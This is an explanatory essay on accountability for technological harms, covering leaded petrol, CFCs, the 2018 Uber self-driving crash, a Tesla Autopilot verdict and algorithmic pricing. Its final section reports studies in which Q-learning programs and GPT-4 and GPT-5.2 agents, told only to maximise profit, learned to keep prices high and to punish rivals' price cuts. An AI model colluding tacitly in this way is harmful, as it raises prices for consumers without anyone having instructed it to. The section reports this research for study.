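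Kettering also saw lead as a way to prepare for an oil shortage, which geologists expected in America within a few decades. Leaded petrol would get high-compression engines onto the road, and drivers could later switch to ethanol. New oilfields and Ethyl's profits ended that plan in the late 1920s, but lead stayed in petrol.

### Warnings and deaths

Before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, several scientists wrote to GM about the danger. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether tetraethyl lead might be a menace to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning. Midgley knew that lead was poisonous and knew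 which question needed an answer, so this was not ignorance in Merton's sense. GM sold the product without answering the question, which fits Merton's third category much better.

The people who made the additive suffered first. In October 1924, workers at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Others had already died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's in New Jersey, but outsiders had not connected the cases. Counts of the deaths at the three sites range from 11 to 19. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway a month before the disaster had found its precautions "grossly inadequate". DuPont's own president, Irénée du Pont, had ordered his technical director to treat production "like a war order", because each day saved would give the company a day's lead over possible competitors.

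At a press conference that month, Midgley poured the fluid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute, and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol anyway.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust gases, was more worried about lead poisoning in the streets than in the factories. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes a speech from April 1925 in which he predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

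That same month Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material that could prevent knock. Yet in 1922 he had written in an engineering paper that alcohol and benzene were known remedies. Later in 1925 Howard wrote to Kettering that Standard's own benzene blend was "equal or superior" to leaded petrol at preventing knock. Kovarik concludes that the claim that there was no alternative was false and that the people making it knew so. His documents show that alternatives existed, but not that ethanol or benzene could have supplied the whole market as cheaply, and benzene causes cancer. Kettering was franker than Midgley, at least in part, telling federal officials that alcohols and benzene's chemical relatives allowed high compression without knock but that most ordinary petrol did not.

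### Kehoe's rule

Kettering was speaking at a conference that the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held in Washington on 20 May 1925, transcribed in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Cumming began by admitting that no federal law gave his service power over a substance like tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that federal chemists had such power over food, and asked Congress to extend it. He estimated that someone breathing the air of a busy New York street for ten hours would take in half a milligram of lead. One authority estimated that a milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning.

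Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired the year before, answered for the industry. He promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone could show that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called lead an "apparent gift of God" and said the decision must rest on facts, not fears.

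Alan Loeb, a historian of the episode, named this position the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Loeb to explain how it worked. Critics had to prove harm while sales continued. The proof would take decades because lead builds up in the body slowly and often causes vague symptoms. In the meantime, the company could pay for the research and find some uncertainty in any study it disliked. Ethyl would be vindicated if lead turned out to be harmless, while the public bore the risk that it wasn't. Kehoe's promise also couldn't have been enforced in court.

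Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted to put the burden of proof on the seller and keep lead off the market until somebody had shown that exhaust fumes didn't poison people. That standard is hard to meet if taken literally, because nobody can prove that a substance never harms anyone, and defenders of lead were still making this point in 1975. Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania labour official, raised the more practical difficulty that if sales stopped, investigators would have no exposed garage workers to examine.

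Ethyl had suspended sales two weeks before the conference and did not resume them until June 1926. Cumming appointed a committee of medical experts, who had about seven months to study garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities. They found no clear cases of poisoning, and reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. To judge exposure in the streets, they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 per cent of the lead had supposedly stayed in the engine, which was an error in Merton's sense. But they also warned that wider use might create dangers they had not been able to study, and that investigation had to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for it and, on Kehoe's advice, left further research to the industry.

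### Forty years of one laboratory

Kehoe later ran a laboratory that the industry built and equipped for him. He was also Ethyl's medical director, and the university paid him a dollar a year. He found lead in people who had never handled tetraethyl lead, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that lead did no harm below a certain threshold.

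Other scientists had told Kehoe in 1925 that something was wrong with his results. Aub reported that normal people had no lead in their urine or stools. David Edsall, dean of public health at Harvard, said that if Kehoe had found lead in his comparison group, there must have been some technical fault. Kehoe later tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, but he also found it in their dishes.

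In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed how large the mistake was, estimating that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. He made the estimate with a much cleaner laboratory than usual, having discovered while trying to measure the age of the earth that lead in the air, water and chemicals of ordinary laboratories was contaminating his samples. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. The next year a senator asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning, and he replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Needleman reports that Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some trustees of his university tried to have him fired.

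Kehoe may have believed everything he said. In 1925 he told the conference that the lead in his comparison group had surprised him as much as anyone, which he probably wouldn't have volunteered if he were lying. Scientists often make honest errors, and rivals usually correct them. Kehoe had hardly any rivals, because the industry paid for nearly all the research on lead and could restrict what its researchers published. His errors could go uncorrected, so the people who arranged this didn't need him to be dishonest.

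### How lead left petrol

Bridbord and Hanson, two young officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), drafted the first American rule limiting lead in petrol on health grounds, which came out in 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from such hazards before 1970. A lobbyist for a lead company offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that children needed lead to grow. Opponents warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries, but only one closed, and it was small and old.

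Lead also ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to new cars to meet limits on other pollutants. Mielke treats this as the real reason that lead was removed from petrol. Bridbord and Hanson answer that the health rule sped up its removal and gave countries without converters a reason to follow. GM, Kettering's old company, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and by the 1970s needed unleaded petrol for its own cars, so it could turn against lead without anyone there becoming more concerned about children.

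Americans burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) attributes lower intelligence and behavioural problems in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults, to leaded petrol. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. In the United States, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to under 5 per cent in the early 1990s. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing contributed, but average blood lead levels closely followed the amount of lead in petrol from year to year.

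### Changing the people, then the rules

Even if Midgley had taken the warnings seriously in 1922 and refused to work on lead, another laboratory would probably have tried tetraethyl lead before long, though this is a guess. Chemists had known of the compound since the 1850s, and oil companies badly wanted a cure for engine knock.

Honest executives would have made more difference. If they had told Cumming's committee what they were telling one another about benzene, its members could have compared lead with another remedy for engine knock instead of with no remedy. If they had let outsiders study the exhaust in 1922, as Henderson said he and others had offered to do, the evidence might have been ready before the companies invested in lead. The bans in New York and elsewhere might have lasted. Much of the fifty-year delay in America can therefore be traced to what particular people said or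 deliberately avoided finding out.

That explains much less about the rest of the world. At the peak in the 1970s and 1980s, almost every country put lead in its petrol. The Soviet Union did so even though its oil industry had no shareholders, although it was also the first country to begin removing lead. Lead was a cheap way to get better fuel from ordinary petrol, and once carmakers had designed engines around that fuel, removing the lead meant changing the refineries or the cars. A US Navy officer told the 1925 conference that leaded petrol was the only satisfactory aviation fuel he had. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn it a century later, and their owners have few satisfactory alternatives.

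With a research budget and the power that federal chemists had over food, Cumming could have kept sales suspended until independent scientists had measured the lead in city air, even if the companies had been just as greedy and secretive. Ethyl would then have had a strong reason to help the scientists finish quickly. Congress created roughly that arrangement in 1970, and it worked even though the industry still wanted to sell lead.

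### Why CFCs seemed safe

In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley for a better refrigerant for Frigidaire, which GM owned. Refrigerators of the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of which are toxic, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Midgley and his colleagues turned to compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that hardly react with anything. In 1930 he breathed in a lungful of one in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He had given a similar demonstration with the lead additive, but this time the claim was true. GM and DuPont sold the new gases as Freon, and manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

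The danger came from the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields life on the ground from that light:

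Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody could have made this argument in 1930, because chemists did not yet know about these reactions and no instrument could detect CFCs in the open air. James Lovelock, a British scientist, later built one that could. He found CFCs over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. By then factories were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of them a year.

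Angrand and colleagues write that society "made the same error" with CFCs as with lead, by adopting a promising technology without regard for its consequences. That seems unfair to the people who adopted CFCs, because nobody knew then that there was a question to ask, whereas an official had asked the right question about leaded petrol before it was first sold.

If Midgley had cared only about human welfare, he would still have chosen CFCs, since they replaced the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. Aub's stricter burden of proof would not have helped either, because testers in 1930 would have exposed animals to the gas and tried to set fire to it, and it would have passed more easily than any of its rivals. So neither bad intentions nor bad incentives explain the ozone damage before 1974, though the incentives do explain why production grew so fast. Someone assigned to find out where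 long-lasting chemicals end up might have caught the problem a few years sooner.

### From hypothesis to treaty

After 1974 CFC makers could no longer plead ignorance, and they responded much as the makers of leaded petrol had responded to Henderson. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, almost the same promise Kehoe had made about lead. Manufacturers called the hypothesis unproven and funded their own research. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In the early 1980s, with no further rules expected, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and found few buyers.

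In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists led by NASA linked the ozone loss to CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

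DuPont probably expected to profit from selling the substitutes, and a treaty that bound every producer meant it could switch without losing customers to cheaper rivals. But profit alone doesn't explain why it reversed its position within weeks, just after the panel reported. The bigger difference from lead is that DuPont did not control the evidence. University chemists proposed the mechanism, and government scientists in two countries took the measurements, so DuPont's promise to stop once somebody proved harm took effect after 14 years.

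Governments later tightened the treaty to end nearly all CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066, because CFCs that escaped from refrigerators and spray cans decades ago are still in the atmosphere.

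## The Uber self-driving crash of 2018 and who was blamed

A self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing its own driving software in the car, a modified Volvo, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Scientists had needed decades to connect leaded petrol and CFCs with the damage they did, but the car's sensors and cameras recorded nearly everything that happened in the last few seconds. People still disagreed about who was at fault.

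The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and it does not assign legal fault.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was still well to the left of its lane. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

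| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
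| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate which way she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing, although the company used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for that situation.

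The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to act, though no alarm sounded. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

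The pause probably mattered less than it seems to, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. At that limit, 1.2 seconds of braking slows a car by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. This rough calculation suggests that without the pause the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software could have saved her by braking seconds earlier.

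The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, but Uber's modifications switched them off whenever its software was driving. The technical reasons both companies gave were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its brakes avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

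### What the safety driver was doing

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

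The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone was distracting her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

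In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that she was only listening to the show and was looking down at a different phone, on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters. If they were right, she was looking away from the road because her employer had told her to. But no trial tested this claim, and it conflicts with what Vasquez had told the NTSB. She had said that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the car's tablet, though the tablet's data showed that she hadn't used it.

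### Four explanations

People have blamed the crash on the software, the driver, the managers and the pressure to show progress. The first three were all causes, in that changing any one of them would probably have saved Herzberg. In Uber's simulation, software from six months after the crash recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. A driver watching the road would probably have avoided her, and so would a car with Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

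The software explains what the car did, but everyone involved knew it was unfinished, which was why Uber was testing it. The NTSB expected such a system to make mistakes and was more interested in why there were so few safeguards to keep a mistake from killing someone.

Vasquez was supposed to be that protection, and she was plainly not doing her job, but another driver might not have done much better. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times. The NTSB called humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and found that the better a system works, the worse people watch it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. Managers seldom checked the videos from the cars, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, so it is unknown how many drivers regular checks would have caught.

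Managers had also removed a safeguard against this. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its safety manager was the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The complaint against these people is negligence, since none of them wanted to hurt anyone.

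Uber's explanation for dropping the second employee is the best evidence of pressure to show progress. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier, and that using one person per car let it put more test vehicles on the road. Arizona was competing to host those tests. In December 2016, after California had threatened legal action over Uber's unauthorised tests there, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, announced, "California may not want you, but we do." Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

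Stricter rules might have helped, but only if somebody had examined the right things. California required permits, and by the time of the crash Uber was also testing in San Francisco. According to the NTSB, all of Uber's Volvos of that model used the same system as the car in Tempe. So a permit didn't guarantee that an official had asked about the brakes.

### Correcting an early account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report. By their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

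The NTSB's findings support only some of this. The sensors did detect an object in time, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave too little weight to the commentators who had blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision, because failures in classifying Herzberg and predicting her path were a large part of what went wrong. They also treated Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking and its separate decision to delay and limit its own as one. The confusion is understandable, since Fortune (2019) reported that March that federal investigators had said early on that the automatic braking was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

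The NTSB made no finding about competitors or the chief executive. Uber's stated fear of false alarms could reflect a wish to look good, but it is also a sensible engineering concern, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause crashes. Kratter and Morrison, lawyers who were trying to clear their client, cite an Uber whistleblower who said that the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, emailed senior staff the day after the crash: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." Even if the email is genuine, Khosrowshahi sent it after the engineers had made their choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could have made a stronger case from the missing second employee than from the brakes.

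### Who faced charges

Herzberg was the first person to be blamed. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that any driver, human or not, would have found it difficult to avoid her because she "came from the shadows". The chief had watched the car's video, but the NTSB later found that the road was much better lit than it looked in the video. Uber settled with Herzberg's family before the end of the month. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reported that the family's lawyer would not reveal the terms.

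Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Because Uber was no longer a suspect, the Maricopa prosecutors no longer had a conflict of interest and took the case back to decide whether to charge anyone else.

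Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, but no engineer, manager or official faced charges. Road safety advocates objected that charging her alone let off her employer, among others, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

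### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* describes the problem of "many hands" in computing. When many people build and run a system, the person closest to a harm is often not the one who made the decisions that led to it, and it can be hard to tell who is to blame. The Tempe crash involved many hands. The president of Velodyne, which made the car's laser sensor, said the sensor could detect Herzberg but did not control when the car braked. The NTSB still worked out which organisation had made nearly every important decision, but it mostly attributed those decisions to Uber's self-driving division as a whole. Readers of its report therefore can't tell which manager removed the second employee.

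Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine's makers cannot predict or control the behaviour it learns in training, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. This describes the Tempe crash poorly, because people had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, ignored people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing and delayed the brakes. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" at those exact moments, but they could foresee that pedestrians would do what she did, since they trained drivers for it.

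The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person can protect the reputation of the system and its makers. The prosecution fits this closely, because only the lowest-ranking person involved faced criminal charges. Visual Expert, a self-published analysis, similarly criticises the NTSB for emphasising how badly people monitor automation and then naming the operator's lapse in monitoring as the probable cause.

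But Elish's idea fits less well if it implies that Vasquez was powerless. She could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal, and she knew that Uber had banned phones. Complacency explains why a driver's attention wanders, but it doesn't fully explain why she started a television show before setting off. She deserved some blame, and the prosecution was unfair mainly because the people who had made her lapse so dangerous were not charged.

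### Does talk of structure excuse the managers?

A critic could say that terms such as "safety culture" and "market pressure" shield executives from blame, much as blaming the driver shielded Uber. Specific people decided to send out one employee instead of two, to keep Volvo's automatic emergency braking off and to leave the driver videos unwatched. On this view, an account that begins with incentives makes these decisions sound like events that nobody controlled.

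The evidence largely supports the critic, because companies under similar pressure did not all act the same way. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers. One named rival is a small sample, but Cruise was competing with Uber to develop self-driving cars. Uber's later changes also showed that it had had a choice. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away, and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. Its engineers had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of their own radars. The changes involved a tradeoff, since Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

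The answer at the first step of the counterfactual test is a fairly clear yes. If Uber's managers had cared more about safety and less about the number of cars on the road, Herzberg would probably have lived. The pressure made their choices tempting but did not force them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident and described it as "predictable and avoidable". At the second step, a rule requiring an independent check of Uber's safeguards could also have saved her, even with the same managers. Such a rule would also have covered the several dozen other companies testing such cars.

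### The Tesla verdict

A jury in Miami was able to consider the responsibility of a driver and a company together, which no court did in Arizona. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

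In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to roughly $243 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla had reportedly declined to settle for $60 million.

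McGee's inattention and Autopilot's design can't be assigned percentages as causes of the crash, any more than the match and the hay can in the barn fire. The jury instead divided responsibility, to decide who should pay. It could therefore find McGee mostly at fault and still hold Tesla partly responsible, whereas the criminal case in Arizona ended with one conviction and no charges against Uber. Because Uber settled quickly, no jury compared its responsibility with the driver's.

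The verdict may not last. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief for Tesla the same day and lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the judges agree, a carmaker could defend itself by showing that its rivals had left out the same safety feature.

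## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

The Uber and Tesla crashes happened when software and drivers failed, but pricing software can cost people money even when it works as its owners hoped. When two shops sell similar goods, each normally has a reason to charge a little less than the other. Shops that agree to stop undercutting each other are colluding, which is illegal in most countries. But they can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects that a price cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. In early laboratory experiments, volunteers often managed it with two sellers, seldom with three and hardly ever with more. Pricing software can also collude tacitly without being instructed to.

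### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two firms, each with its own pricing program. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so a firm could charge slightly more than its rival and still keep some customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, which both firms would charge if each chose the price that was most profitable in the current round alone, given the other's price. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, was about 1.92. The programs could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

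The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each one kept a table with a score for every price in every situation it could face. A situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 scores. A score estimated how much profit a price would bring, now and later. After each round the program updated the score for the price it had just charged:

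new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, controls how much a single round can change a score. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the program puts on the future, and Calvano and colleagues usually set it at 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

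The programs started with no information about demand and no instruction to collude. They couldn't send messages, but each had access to the other's past prices. Calvano and colleagues ran a pair until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

### Measuring the profit gain

They measured the result as a share of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring:

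profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Suppose two bakeries would each earn £100 a day if they competed and £200 if they had the same owner. If their pricing programs earn them £180 each, the profit gain is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8, or 80 per cent. In this example, each bakery's profit is also 80 per cent higher than under competition, but the two figures can differ. If the monopoly profit were only £110 each and the bakeries earned £108, the profit gain would still be 80 per cent, but each bakery would earn only 8 per cent more than under competition.

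In the simulated market, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the learning settings, and 85 per cent in the case Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71 per cent.

### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent in the next round, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.

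Economists call this response a punishment, though it involves no ill will. The program sets a low price after a rival's cut because its table gives that price the best score. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the program that had cut its price lost on average 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and programs that put no weight on future profits are not deterred by a response. In both cases profits fell close to the competitive level. So the high prices came from programs that had learned to respond to each other, which economists call collusion, though nobody had designed them to do it.

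### Is the result just a quirk of slow learners?

The most obvious objection is that the programs took far too long. With mid-range settings, a pair of programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. If a shop changed its prices every ten minutes, that would take about 16 years, and few shops would let a program try random prices for that long.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and that firms could train a program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The programs then recovered most of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Training in advance therefore speeds up collusion, but a program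 must still learn to coordinate with each new rival.

Another objection is that the result depends on the learning method. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, in every possible pairing. The products were identical, and the cheapest seller took every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near competitive prices. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

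Identical products make undercutting more tempting, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since Calvano and colleagues had also found a profit gain of more than 77 per cent with identical products. The learning method evidently matters a lot. Their experiment showed that programs can learn to collude by trial and error, but most programs that learn this way may not end up colluding.

### Language models that fear price wars

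The objection about speed applies much less to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a firm can give one a written instruction and let it start setting prices the same day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. In each of 300 rounds, each model read the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, and then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its rival was a computer.

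Two versions of the instructions differed only at the end of the opening paragraph. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged the model to try risky or aggressive prices and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs with each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Most managers would probably consider either version harmless. Models given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the lower prices under the second version did not come from new information.

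One reason for the difference may be that models with the first version wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much. This is good evidence that the notes affected prices, but the effect was modest, and the models mentioned price wars in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

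In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. Each firm earned 27.19 on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a profit gain of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 43 per cent. The much more capable model still kept prices high, though its profit gain was about half that of the Q-learning programs.

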